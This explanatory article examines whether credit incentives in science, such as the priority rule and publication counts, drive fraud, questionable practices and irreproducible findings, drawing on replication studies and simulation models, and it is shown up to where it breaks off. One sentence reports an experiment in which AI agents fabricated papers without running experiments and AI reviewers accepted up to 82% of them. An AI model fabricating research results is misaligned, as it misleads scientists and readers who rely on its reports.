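# Credit incentives as a cause of fraud, hype and irreproducible research

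## Credit, priority and the ways research goes wrong

In the study of how science works, credit is the recognition that scientists give one another for their contributions, along with the jobs and grants that follow. It is a large part of what scientists work for. A discovery rarely brings its maker money directly, since anyone can use a published result for free, but a reputation for discoveries brings a career. People who study science disagree about whether the reward that drives scientists to discover things also makes their findings less reliable. The disagreement has sharpened since the early 2010s, when researchers who repeated well-known studies in psychology and medicine often failed to get the same results.

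Under a custom called the priority rule, the first to publish a finding gets all or most of the credit for it. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), notes that everyone else working towards the same goal loses out, however close they came. Patent offices follow written guidelines that differ from country to country, but scientific priority, according to *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, rests on unwritten rules that apply everywhere, and it becomes clear only as scientists credit one another.

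Scientists have quarrelled over priority for centuries. Isaac Newton worked out calculus in the 1660s but kept most of it to himself, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published his own version in 1684. When Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of plagiarism, Leibniz appealed to the Royal Society of London. In 1712 a committee of the society ruled for Newton, who was the society's president and had drafted much of the committee's report. Historians now think the two men developed calculus independently. Under today's custom of crediting whoever publishes first, Leibniz would have had the better case.

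Scientists now turn credit into a living mainly through publications. Hiring committees and grant panels look at how many papers a scientist has, where they appeared and how often others cite them, while prize committees look for whoever was first. The number of papers needed to get hired has risen, at least in some places. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures showing that junior evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, the French national research agency, had on average 12.5 publications when hired in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Scientists also lose credit by coming second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses a public archive of protein structures to find races between teams in structural biology. The losing teams were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations, a real loss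 but a much smaller one than a winner-takes-all priority rule would suggest.

### Fraud, questionable practices, hype and honest error

A laboratory's report that a new drug lowers blood pressure could turn out to be false for several quite different reasons. Complaints about bad science often fail to distinguish between them.

The researchers may have committed fraud, which is deliberately fabricating, falsifying or misreporting results, by making up some of the readings. Or they may have taken every reading honestly but used questionable research practices, which bias the results but fall short of fraud. For example, they may have looked at six outcomes, dropped a few inconvenient patients, split the sample by age and sex, and written up the one comparison that worked. They may have hyped the result, presenting it as stronger, more general or more important than the evidence supports, by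 announcing a treatment for hypertension when the data showed a small drop in blood pressure in forty middle-aged men. Or they may have made an honest error by using the weak methods common in their field, testing forty men when the question needed four hundred, and been misled by chance.

Only fraud requires bad intent. A researcher who tries six analyses can sincerely come to believe that the one that worked was the right one all along, and people who oversell their results often believe their own claims. Weak methods require no intent at all. Smaldino and McElreath mention researchers who followed their field's standard methods and found apparent neural responses to emotional stimuli in a dead Atlantic salmon. A brain scan takes readings at thousands of points, and unless researchers correct for the number of readings, some will look like responses by chance.

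Fraud is probably the least common of the four. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* (2020) cites surveys that put its prevalence below about 2%. Credit incentives could contribute to any of them, in different ways. In *Statistical Rigor and the Perils of Chance*, Button (2016) treats low power and undisclosed flexibility in analysis as separate faults, and argues that the publication and funding system sustains both by rewarding positive results over rigorous methods.

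### What share of positive results are true

Honest error alone can fill a literature with false findings. The share of findings that are false depends on three quantities. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. The false positive rate is the probability that a study reports an effect when there is none, and by convention scientists usually accept a rate of 0.05. The base rate is the share of tested hypotheses that are true.

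People tend to forget the base rate. In *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, Bird (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers told sixty Harvard medical students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it that is 95% accurate. They then asked how likely it was that someone who tested positive had the disease. Almost half the students answered 95%. The right answer is just under 2%, because so few people have the disease that most positive results come from healthy people.

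Hypotheses work the same way. Take 1,000 of them, with a base rate of 0.1, so that 100 are true and 900 false. At a power of 0.8, scientists who test them all will detect 80 of the true ones. At a false positive rate of 0.05 they will also "detect" 45 of the false ones. That makes 125 positive results, of which 80, or 64%, are true. Now let the power fall to 0.24. The 45 false positives stay where they were, but the true positives drop to 24, and the share of positive results that are true falls to 24 out of 69, about 35%. In general:

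share true = (base rate × power) / (base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The power of 0.24 comes from Smaldino and McElreath, who collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. It is the mean power to detect a small effect, defined as a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, and power is higher for bigger effects. A survey of over 12,000 effect sizes in psychology, which *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* also cites, found a median power of about 36%. At that power, 44% of the positive results in the example are true.

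Statistical power still matters after a study has found a significant result. Such a result is less likely to be true if it comes from a field of low-powered studies than from a field of high-powered ones, because low-powered studies produce fewer true positives relative to false ones. *The N-Pact Factor* (2014) describes a common misconception that power stops mattering once a study has found an effect, since the study evidently had enough.

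*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this way of thinking famous. Ioannidis wrote the formula using the odds that a hypothesis is true instead of the base rate used above (a base rate of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9), and he added two complications that matter for credit. One is bias, which he defined as the share of analyses that should have been negative but that researchers report as findings anyway, through selective reporting or manipulated analysis. In the example at power 0.8, a bias of 10% cuts the share of positive findings that are true from 64% to 39%, nearly as large a drop as reducing the power to 0.24 would cause. His list of sources of bias includes studies done only to qualify for promotion or tenure.

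He also considers the effect of several teams testing the same hypothesis. If ten teams test each one and any single positive result attracts notice, the share of true findings in the same example drops to about 22%. Competition for a discovery can therefore make findings less reliable even when every team is honest.

Ioannidis concluded that in most designs and settings a research claim is more likely to be false than true. Replying to him, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect but found his proof partly circular. They argued that his model gives studies so little weight as evidence that hardly any could have raised the probability of a hypothesis above 50%. The simpler calculation does not depend on his assumptions about bias, but its accuracy depends on the base rate, which nobody can observe directly. Bird takes the 10% figure for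 psychology from an analysis by other researchers.

### How often findings replicate

A finding is replicable if researchers obtain it again when they repeat the study with new data. In 2012, scientists from the biotechnology company Amgen raised an early alarm when they reported that they had satisfactorily replicated only six of 53 studies in cancer research and related fields. In a 2016 survey by the journal *Nature*, 52% of 1,576 scientists agreed that there was a significant reproducibility crisis.

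SCORE, a much larger programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The team obtained a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% of the papers when each paper counts once. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The success rate depended a good deal on how success was defined, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across the thirteen measures the team tried. The highest rate came from pooling the new data with the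 old, which counts the original result as evidence in the test of its own replicability.

Laboratory biology in Brazil did worse. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026), in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, had 56 laboratories repeat 56 published experiments that used three common methods. An independent committee accepted the replications of 45 experiments as valid, and between 20% and 44% of these experiments replicated, depending on which of five preset criteria was used. Some replications had too little statistical power because the measurements varied more than the planners had expected, but rates were still low among the 35 experiments with adequate power, at 26% to 38% on three of the criteria.

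The Institute for Replication, a network that rechecks published social science, mostly applied an easier test, which was to reanalyse the original data. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) report the results for 110 recent articles in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*. They call a result computationally reproducible if the same data and procedures yield it again, and robust if it survives other reasonable choices of analysis. About 85% of the claims were reproducible, and 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction when the teams varied the analysis. All the articles came from journals that require authors to share data and code, so the team regards these rates as a possible upper bound. That caution seems warranted, since the Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's researchers could precisely reproduce only about half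 of the claims they checked in this way.

### From replication rates to causes

None of these rates establishes a cause. The table uses the formula above, with Ioannidis's bias term added and the false positive rate held at 0.05.

| Base rate | Power | Bias | Share of positive results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | none | 64% |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 5% | 48% |
| 0.10 | 0.42 | none | 48% |
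| 0.055 | 0.80 | none | 48% |

A little selective reporting, halving the original studies' power, or working in a field where good ideas are twice as hard to find would each produce roughly SCORE's result if a team repeated the studies with near-perfect power. Tyner and colleagues point out that a real replication can also fail through bad luck, or because it differs from the original in some way that seemed unimportant, and that a single failure does not show the original claim to be wrong.

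Bird argues that a high rate of failed replications is what we should expect from high-quality science in a difficult field. He imagines a Professor S, who tests hypotheses of which 10% are true, using methods that are right 95% of the time. A third of her positive results are false, and when others fail to repeat them she looks like a shoddy scientist, though she isn't one. Bird does not claim that this is the whole explanation, but he thinks reformers could eliminate every questionable practice and still face many failed replications.

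The base rate of true hypotheses cannot explain everything in the data, however. Brodeur and colleagues found that published test statistics cluster just above the threshold for significance, and that the cluster disappears when other people redo the analyses. Honest tests of mostly false hypotheses would not produce this cluster, so authors or journals are selecting results for significance. This does not show that credit is the cause, since a scientist with no interest in recognition might also leave a dull null result unpublished.

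Comparing scientists with different amounts of credit at stake would give more direct evidence. The Brazilian data contain a hint of this kind. The more papers the senior author had published in the preceding five years, the weaker the evidence for the effect when the experiment was replicated (a correlation of −0.31). But the Initiative tested many possible predictors and warns that most of the correlations it found are weak and could be due to chance.

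There are broadly three positions on the role of credit. The first is that credit corrupts research, because rewarding publication favours whatever methods produce the most papers, even when nobody cheats, as in a model by Smaldino and McElreath. The second is that the desire for credit matters less than people suppose, because scientists who cared only about the truth would also hurry, exaggerate and occasionally deceive. The third, defended by some philosophers, including Philip Kitcher and Strevens, is that the benefits of credit outweigh its harms, because seeking it spreads scientists across different problems and methods when they might otherwise all choose the most promising one.

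## The case that rewarding publications selects for poor methods

The best-known argument that credit corrupts research, made by Smaldino and McElreath, applies even if every scientist is honest. They think research methods meet the conditions for natural selection: variation, some effect of that variation on survival or reproduction, and inheritance. Laboratories differ in how carefully they work. Careless work tends to produce papers faster, and papers help scientists win jobs and grants. Students pick up the habits of the lab that trained them, and other scientists imitate labs that are doing well. So if the labs that publish most also train and influence the most people, their methods will spread, and a field can get steadily worse even while everyone in it is trying to find the truth. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer because long-necked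 animals ate better and left more offspring, not because individual giraffes stretched them.

To check that the argument held together, they turned it into a computer simulation.

### How the model works

The simulated field has 100 laboratories, each described by three numbers. Power, W, is the probability that the lab gets a positive result when its hypothesis is true. It is broader than statistical power because it covers the whole process from hypothesis to claim, so a lab that runs small studies but keeps trying analyses until one gives a positive result can have high power. Effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and represents the care the lab takes over its samples, data and analyses. The replication rate, r, is the share of the lab's investigations that repeat published work.

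Time moves in steps. At each step a lab begins an investigation with probability

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

which means that careful labs begin fewer studies. The lab then picks a hypothesis. With probability r it takes one from the published literature, and otherwise it takes a new one, which has a 10% chance of being true. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability W. A false one gives a positive result with probability

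W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

A lab could reach perfect power by declaring every hypothesis true, but it would then declare the false ones true as well, so the formula gives a false positive rate of 1 when power (W) is 1. When W is below 1, more effort lowers the false positive rate.

Journals in the model publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. A new finding earns its lab one point. Journals also publish all replications, whatever the outcome, and each earns the lab that ran it half a point. When another lab tries to replicate a finding, the original lab gains a tenth of a point if the replication succeeds and loses 100 points if it fails.

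At the end of each step, the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again and copies the one with the most points to create a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's power, effort and replication rate rather than choosing its own, but any trait that the experimenters allow to evolve has a 1% chance of changing by a small random amount, typically about one unit for effort. Smaldino and McElreath ran each version for a million steps and averaged the results of 50 runs.

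### What a careless lab gains

The labs start with power of 0.8 and effort of 75, which gives the conventional false positive rate: 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × 75) = 0.05. When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power evolve, power and the false positive rate both rose to 1, and labs confirmed every hypothesis they tested. They call this case unrealistic because nobody could get away with it. Reviewers can measure at least the statistical part of a lab's power, but they find false positives hard to spot. So in the more important run, they held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, and effort fell to the bottom of its range.

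The formulas show why. The table gives the output of a single lab over 100 time steps if it tests only new hypotheses.

| Effort | Studies begun | False positive rate | True findings published | False findings published | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 0.20 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 31% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.67 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 12% |

The least careful lab publishes 68 papers, compared with the careful lab's eight. Most of the difference comes from false positives, which make each study more than five times as likely to yield something publishable. Only a small part comes from saving time, which lets the careless lab begin 1.6 times as many studies. Even cutting effort from 75 to 74 raises a lab's output by about 0.6%, and small advantages like this add up over enough rounds of copying.

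The careless lab also publishes more true findings, because effort in this model does not increase statistical power. But readers cannot tell its eight true findings from its sixty false ones. Smaldino and McElreath concede that a statistician would expect more careful work to improve power too. They defend the assumption as a fair description of researchers who adjust their analyses after seeing the data.

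They think their conclusion holds as long as negative results are harder to publish than positive ones or lower effort raises output. The first condition matters much more. If journals published negative results as readily as positive ones, and labs got the same credit for both, the least careful lab's advantage would shrink from nearly ninefold to 1.6-fold.

The simulations don't show how fast this would happen. A simulated lab lasts about 100 steps, so a million steps is about 10,000 lab lifetimes, or 300,000 years if a real lab lasts 30 years. Smaldino and McElreath note that the change would be faster if scientists actively imitated successful rivals. But the pace depends on mutation rates that they chose for illustration, so we can't tell from the model alone whether a few decades of pressure to publish would do noticeable damage.

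### Why replication and penalties did not stop the decline

Smaldino and McElreath originally reported that replication did not stop effort from collapsing in their model, even though careless labs publish more false findings and lose as much credit for each one that fails to replicate as 100 new findings would bring. In that report, labs began by replicating 1% of the time, and when this rate could evolve, it rose to about 8%.

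The 8% came from a programming error. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, describe how a programmer rebuilt the model from its written description before looking at the original code. The other results held up, but the original program had ignored each lab's own replication rate and always used the initial 1%. With the error corrected, replication rose to nearly 100% of research after about 730,000 steps, then fell again. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the error.

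The payoffs explain this rise and fall. Leaving penalties aside, a careful lab that tests a new hypothesis has a 12.5% chance of earning one point, whereas a replication earns half a point for certain. So labs take up replication. But journals accept replications whatever the result, so a lab gains nothing by doing them carefully, and effort keeps falling. Once effort drops below about 4, a test of a new hypothesis is more likely than not to give a positive result. New hypotheses then earn more points on average than replications, and labs go back to testing them. The false positive rate ends up at 0.67, just as it does without replication.

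Smaldino and McElreath also made the labs in their model replicate studies. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. To find out why, they compared labs with effort of 75 and labs with effort of 15 in a simpler model without evolution. With enough replication, the careful labs could earn more on average. But the highest earners were still careless labs that had by luck avoided a failed replication, and in the full model the highest earners are the ones that produce new labs.

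A harsher penalty would not help much. A lab that loses 100 points already has almost no chance of reproducing, so taking away 1,000 would change little. The probability of detection matters more, and in the full model it is low. A hundred labs can carry out at most 10,000 replications in the 100 steps that a typical lab lasts, spread over a literature of up to a million results. Most labs close before anyone has tried to replicate more than a small fraction of their papers.

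### The evidence from statistical power

A simulation can show that an argument is coherent, but not that it describes real science, so Smaldino and McElreath also looked at statistical power. The psychologist Jacob Cohen complained in 1962 that most psychology studies had too little power, and methodologists have repeated the complaint ever since. If researchers had only needed to be told about the problem, power should have risen.

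Their mean power of 0.24 comes from 44 reviews. They took 25 from two older surveys, covering 1960 to 1984, and found the other 19 among papers citing one of those surveys. Power did not improve between 1960 and 2011, and time explained about 0.1% of the variation between reviews.

This is weaker support than it appears. Selection would explain why calls for higher statistical power failed, but so would stubbornness or tight budgets. Power was also already low in 1960, before competition for academic jobs became as intense as it is now, which counts somewhat against the idea that competition lowered it. Researchers who cite a famous complaint about low power may also tend to review literatures where they expect to find it. Smaldino and McElreath themselves say that one can learn little from such sparse data about the process that produced them.

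Psychology has since changed. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* covers 903 articles in 24 journals. The share reporting a power analysis, a calculation of how large a sample the study needed, rose from 10% in 2015 and 2016 to 30% in 2020 and 2021. Reporting a calculation is easy and does not guarantee a larger sample. Better evidence comes from *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, which examines p values from 240,355 articles published from 2004 to 2024. A p value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect, and values just under the threshold of 0.05 are a common sign of weak or selectively reported studies. In every subdiscipline, the typical study now reports markedly stronger p values than before. Articles with strong p values also appear more often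 in top journals and attract more citations, although robust research still does not seem to bring matching career success.

Smaldino and McElreath wrote that existing incentives would "necessarily" degrade scientific practice unless something changed. Several journals did begin to require authors to justify their sample sizes. But psychologists seem to have improved their methods without much help from hiring committees, which we would not expect if a strong form of the selection argument were true.

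Trends in output also fit the argument poorly. In the model, output rises as care declines. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, compared scientists who began publishing in 1996–1999 with those who began in 2011–2014, across five fields of science, engineering and health. In their first ten years, the later group put their names on 22% to 46% more papers, but the number of authors per paper grew by 39% to 62%. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person fell by 9% in the life sciences, rose by 8% in chemistry and materials science, and did not clearly change in the other three fields. The rise in chemistry and materials science disappeared under other reasonable analyses. The longer publication lists of biologists hired by the CNRS may therefore be due in good part to longer author lists.

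A defender of the selection argument could reply that output would also be flat in a field whose methods were already as bad as they could get. Each paper may also take more work than it once did. Leibel left out the social sciences, which supplied much of the evidence on statistical power. The figures are evidence against a continuing decline in care since the late 1990s, but they do not rule one out.

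### Selection and deliberate choice

Scientists might also cut corners because it helps their careers. Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, model a scientist who does whatever is best for their career. The hurried scientist in the philosopher Remco Heesen's work on speed does the same. Higginson and Munafò's scientist can collect 2,000 observations in total, but setting up each study reduces that number. The scientist chooses how to divide the observations between exploratory studies, which look for new effects, and confirmatory studies, which check earlier findings, and how large to make each exploratory study. Journals accept exploratory studies only if their results are significant, and they prefer larger samples. Each further paper adds less to the scientist's career than the one before, but novel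 findings count extra.

The best strategy for a scientist's career is to spend most of the budget on exploratory studies with a power of only 10% to 40%. About half of the resulting papers reach wrong conclusions. False positives also drive the choice of small samples. If they did nothing for the scientist's career, the best sample size would be four times as large.

Bornmann and Osório (2026), in *The scientific game*, also treat researchers as strategic players, and argue that performance metrics induce high effort but leave room for manipulation. This is compatible with falling effort in Smaldino and McElreath's sense, since a scientist can work very hard and still produce careless papers.

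Selection, unlike deliberate choice, can explain how bad methods could persist among scientists who sincerely want to get things right and don't know that their habits help their careers. It also explains why some mistakes are more common than others. Smaldino and McElreath observe that psychologists' shared misunderstandings of statistics tend to make positive results more likely, and that career-damaging misunderstandings are much rarer. Scientists who deliberately chose bad methods to advance their careers would not need to misunderstand statistics.

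The two accounts also predict different responses to a change in incentives. A strategist whose employer stops counting papers should start running larger studies at once. Someone who learned as a student that small studies are good enough will probably keep running them, and the field will improve only as new researchers replace older ones or teachers change what they teach. Psychology improved over about a decade, which seems too fast for replacement alone and suggests that many researchers knowingly changed their methods.

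Researchers also disagree about remedies. Smaldino and McElreath worry mainly about committees that count papers. Higginson and Munafò find that committees that prize novelty can do harm by considering only a scientist's few best papers, because a single striking result then counts for so much. They want committees to consider more of a scientist's work.

Smaldino and McElreath suspect that both processes are at work. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) combines them in a single simulation. In this simulation, selection alone would push people entirely towards whatever the metric rewards, but their own motivation to do valuable work can restrain it.

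### When careful methods can survive

Smaldino and McElreath's labs draw hypotheses as if from a bag, and 10% are true however hard the lab thinks about which to test. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, change this. In their model, effort also goes into theory and reading, which help a lab pick better hypotheses. The share of a lab's hypotheses that are true is

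(b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

where b₀ is the share at minimum effort and b₁ is the share that a lab approaches as its effort grows. They also rewrote the false positive formula so that a field's methods set a floor below which no amount of effort can push the rate.

They compared three kinds of field. Effort collapsed where only 1% of hypotheses were true, and also where 25% were true and labs got these better hypotheses without working for them. But where labs had to work to raise the share of true hypotheses from 1% towards 25%, effort rose and false positives fell almost to their minimum. In that third case, a lab that reduced its effort slightly would test worse hypotheses while still testing them quite strictly, so it would have fewer positive results to publish.

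Stewart and Plotkin stress that the bad outcome never goes away in this model. The good one is also more fragile than it sounds. Suppose, in their example with a false positive floor of 4%, that effort slows labs down as much as in the original model but loses them no true positives, and that labs use the most sensitive techniques available. A lab with effort of about 7 then publishes 0.21 papers per time step, and one with effort of 2 publishes 0.19, so labs gain nothing by gradually reducing their effort. But a lab at minimum effort, which calls every hypothesis true, publishes one paper per step, nearly five times as many as the careful lab. Labs that change their methods gradually will therefore stay careful, but if one abandoned all standards at once, it would out-publish the others and they would copy it. Real journals would presumably turn such a lab away, but then good science would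 depend on the journals as well as on theory.

Replication did more good here. In some fields where theory alone could not sustain careful work, also replicating a tenth of studies was enough. Replication without theory still failed, as Smaldino and McElreath had found. Replication worked best as a fixed policy, because labs tended to give it up when they had the choice.

### The assumptions that carry the result

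The model's result depends on labs reproducing according to their output, though the exact rule matters less. Smaldino and two colleagues tried a gentler rule in a later paper, *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, where labs reproduced in proportion to their payoffs. According to Kohrt and colleagues, this did not change the overall pattern. But the evidence that real science works this way is thin. Smaldino and McElreath cite research showing that a small number of elite universities, which typically publish a great deal, train most new professors. So some labs do have many more descendants than others, but hiring data don't show whether those labs are careless or whether their students inherit the carelessness.

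The 10% base rate is a guess. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, which uses the same model, calls the figure speculative and suggests something closer to 50% for treatments that have reached phase III trials, the large trials late in a drug's development. At 50%, the least careful lab would publish 2.8 times as many papers as the careful one, and 55% of its findings would be true. The problem would be much milder, but labs would still gain by cutting effort. Stewart and Plotkin showed that letting the base rate depend on effort can reverse this result.

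Weak detection matters too, and institutions can improve it. The study of random audits, as its title suggests, argues that checking labs could be worth the cost. Detection could also get worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model a field in which authors choose between exploratory research and papers built to win acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful checking and a quick look for outward signs of quality. In their model, papers built for acceptance add to reviewers' workload, which pushes reviewers toward quick looks that reward those same papers.

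Such a field can settle into either of two states. If enough authors write papers built for acceptance and enough reviewers are careless, the rest follow. If few enough do so, careful work becomes the norm. When only one group has passed its threshold, the outcome depends on the starting point and on which group adapts faster. AI makes papers built for acceptance easier to produce, so a smaller share of careless reviewers is enough to make them worthwhile. The numbers in the model are illustrative, but Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that AI agents had fabricated without running any experiments.

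In their model, temporary support for careful reviewing can have lasting effects if it moves the field far enough towards the better state. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the decline would resume as soon as the support ended, because careless labs publish more at every level of effort.

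## The case that credit makes rational scientists hurry

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, careless labs would lose most of their advantage if journals published negative results as readily as positive ones. The philosopher Remco Heesen argues that scientists would still cut corners. In *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable* (Heesen, 2018), he assumes that journals have no preference for positive results and that nobody commits fraud or tries several analyses to find one that works. Scientists decide only how long to work on a study before publishing it. Even so, a scientist who wants as much credit as possible will stop sooner than is best for everyone else.

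### The choice between speed and rigour

In Heesen's model, a scientist picks a level of confidence, p, and works on a study until the result has at least that chance of holding up. A result holds up if later studies on balance support it, or if nobody tries to repeat it. A theorem holds up if nobody finds a mistake in it.

The speed function, λ(p), is the number of studies the scientist can expect to finish per unit of time at confidence level p. Heesen assumes that more reliable work takes longer, so λ falls as p rises. It falls faster and faster, because going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes more extra time than going from 0.7 to 0.8. Perfect certainty would take forever, so λ approaches zero as p approaches 1.

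The finished paper then goes to reviewers, who make mistakes. They accept a sound paper with probability β and a flawed one with probability α, which is above zero. If a sound published paper earns credit cₐ and a flawed one earns cₑ, the scientist's expected credit per unit of time is

C(p) = λ(p) × [β cₐ p + α cₑ (1 − p)]

The value of the work to society, V(p), follows the same formula, with vₐ and vₑ in place of cₐ and cₑ. Heesen assumes that sound papers earn credit in proportion to their social value, so he can set cₐ and vₐ equal. He also assumes that a flawed paper is worth less to society than to its author (vₑ < cₑ).

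The argument depends mostly on this last assumption. Heesen supports it by pointing out that scientists often keep citing refuted findings as if they were true, even after a journal has retracted them. Some mistaken work also earns lasting respect, such as Joseph Priestley's research on phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Society benefits less from errors than the scientists who publish them do. A false report that a drug works can mislead other researchers and harm patients, and the error takes more effort to correct after publication.

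From these assumptions Heesen proves that the p that earns the most credit is never higher than the p that is best for society, and that outside a few special cases it is lower. The full proofs are in a companion paper, *Expediting the Flow of Knowledge Versus Rushing into Print* (Heesen, 2025), but the main idea is short. Credit equals social value plus a surplus, which is the credit that flawed papers earn beyond what they are worth:

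surplus = α (cₑ − vₑ)(1 − p) λ(p)

The surplus shrinks as p rises, because a more careful scientist publishes fewer papers and a smaller share of them are flawed. A scientist who has chosen the p that earns the most credit could not gain credit by working faster, but the surplus would grow, so social value would fall. If they worked slightly slower, they would lose almost no credit, because the credit curve is flat at its peak, and the surplus would shrink, so society would gain.

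### A worked example

Heesen illustrates the speed function with the curve 1 − p² but puts no numbers on credit. The payoffs below are invented. Suppose that journals publish everything, that a result that replicates earns one point of credit, and that a result that fails to replicate earns half a point, because its author enjoys some recognition before anyone finds the flaw. Expected credit per period is then

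(1 − p²) × [p + ½(1 − p)] = ½(1 + p)²(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. If failed results are worthless to society, social value is p(1 − p²), which peaks at 1/√3, or about 0.58. If each failure does as much harm as a good result does good, social value is (2p − 1)(1 − p²), and the peak moves to about 0.77. The table shows what a scientist would produce over 100 periods at each of these levels.

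| Chance that a result replicates | Results published | Results that replicate | Credit earned | Net social value if failures do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (most credit) | 89 | 30 | 59 | −30 |
| 0.58 (best if failures are worthless) | 67 | 38 | 53 | 10 |
| 0.77 (best if failures do harm) | 41 | 32 | 36 | 22 |

The scientist who maximises credit publishes a third more papers than the one who aims for 0.58, but fewer findings that replicate. If findings that fail to replicate do harm, society would be better off if the scientist who maximises credit published nothing.

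The gap closes when flawed work earns nothing and is worth nothing. Credit and social value are then both p(1 − p²), and the scientist chooses 0.58 even if they care only about credit. Cutting the credit for a failed result from half a point to a quarter would narrow the gap, because the scientist would then choose 0.48. In Heesen's model, perfect reviewers would also close the gap, because flawed papers would never appear.

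Even at 0.58, 42% of results fail to replicate. In this example, a scientist who cared only about the good of science would accept that failure rate, because perfecting each study would leave time for too few studies. So we can't judge from a field's replication rate alone whether its scientists are hurrying too much. Heesen's theorem shows which way credit pushes them, but not how far. The size of the gap here comes entirely from the invented payoffs.

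### What rivals add

The scientist in Heesen's model has no competitors and hurries only because time spent on one paper leaves less for the next. Under the priority rule, a scientist with competitors also has reason to hurry because someone else might publish first.

In *Researcher's Dilemma* (2017), the economists Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti model a race in which each researcher has a breakthrough at an unpredictable moment and keeps it private. The researcher then decides how long to develop the idea before disclosing it and establishing priority. Waiting improves the work but gives a rival, who may already have the same idea, more time to publish first. When two equally able researchers compete, the race has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither would want to change alone.

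A much simplified version, again with invented numbers, shows the forces at work. Suppose that the quality of an idea rises with time m along the curve 1 − e^(−am), where a is the speed at which researchers develop ideas. Each researcher has breakthroughs at a constant rate h and discounts future rewards at a rate r, and whoever publishes second gets nothing. It pays to wait as long as quality is growing, in percentage terms, faster than r + h, which combines the cost of delay with the risk of losing the race. In equilibrium, researchers publish when quality reaches

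a / (a + r + h)

With a = 1 and r = 0.25, a researcher with no rival publishes at 80% of the quality the idea could reach. A rival with h = 0.75 lowers this to 50%. If both researchers become twice as fast at having breakthroughs, quality falls to 36%, because each is at greater risk of being scooped. If they instead become twice as fast at developing their ideas, quality rises from 50% to 67%. Making scientists more productive can therefore make their published work worse if it speeds up discovery rather than development. Bobtcheff and colleagues also find, in their more general model, that better discovery and better development have contrasting effects on quality.

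Researchers also choose which projects to compete on. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein include this choice in a similar model and predict that the most promising projects will attract the most rivals and therefore be the most rushed.

Competition can shrink sample sizes even if nobody calculates the risk of losing. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulated a population of scientists in which successful research strategies spread, much as in Smaldino and McElreath's model. The scientists compete to be first to a statistically significant result. An earlier summary, *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2019), describes the basic trade-off: a larger sample gives a study more statistical power but takes longer to collect, so a rival is more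 likely to get there first. When the simulation rewarded priority, the population evolved towards smaller samples, research became less reliable and the average study became less informative.

Higher rewards for second place softened this effect. In the simplified race above, giving the runner-up a share s of the winner's reward makes the risk of losing matter less, so h in the formula becomes h(1 − s). With the same numbers as before, quality rises from 50% when the runner-up gets nothing to 62% when the runner-up gets half, and to 80% when both get the same, which is what a researcher without a rival would achieve. The losing structural biology teams mentioned earlier received 21% fewer citations than the winners. If that were their only loss, quality in this example would be 71%. Journals that agree to publish scooped work are trying to raise the runner-up's share. But even equal rewards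 would not solve Heesen's problem, since a scientist who hurries would still finish more papers.

In the simulations of Tiokhin and colleagues, making each study harder to start also helped. Suppose a study takes one day per participant. Cutting the sample from 100 people to 50 halves the time it takes, so the scientist can run twice as many studies. If each study also needs 200 days of preparation, the same cut shortens it only from 300 days to 250, so the scientist gives up just as much statistical power to run only a fifth more studies. Efforts to make research more efficient, such as quicker approvals and cheaper equipment, could therefore make small studies more attractive. But making studies harder to start also means that fewer get done.

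### How far the objections go

Scientists who publish errors can lose their reputations, and a large enough penalty would close the gap. In the worked example, if a failed result lost its author as much credit as a good one earned, the author would aim for 0.77. That would be ideal if a failed result did society as much harm as a good one did good. If failures were merely worthless, the author would be too cautious and would produce 32 findings that replicate instead of 38. Heavy enough penalties could therefore even reverse Heesen's conclusion.

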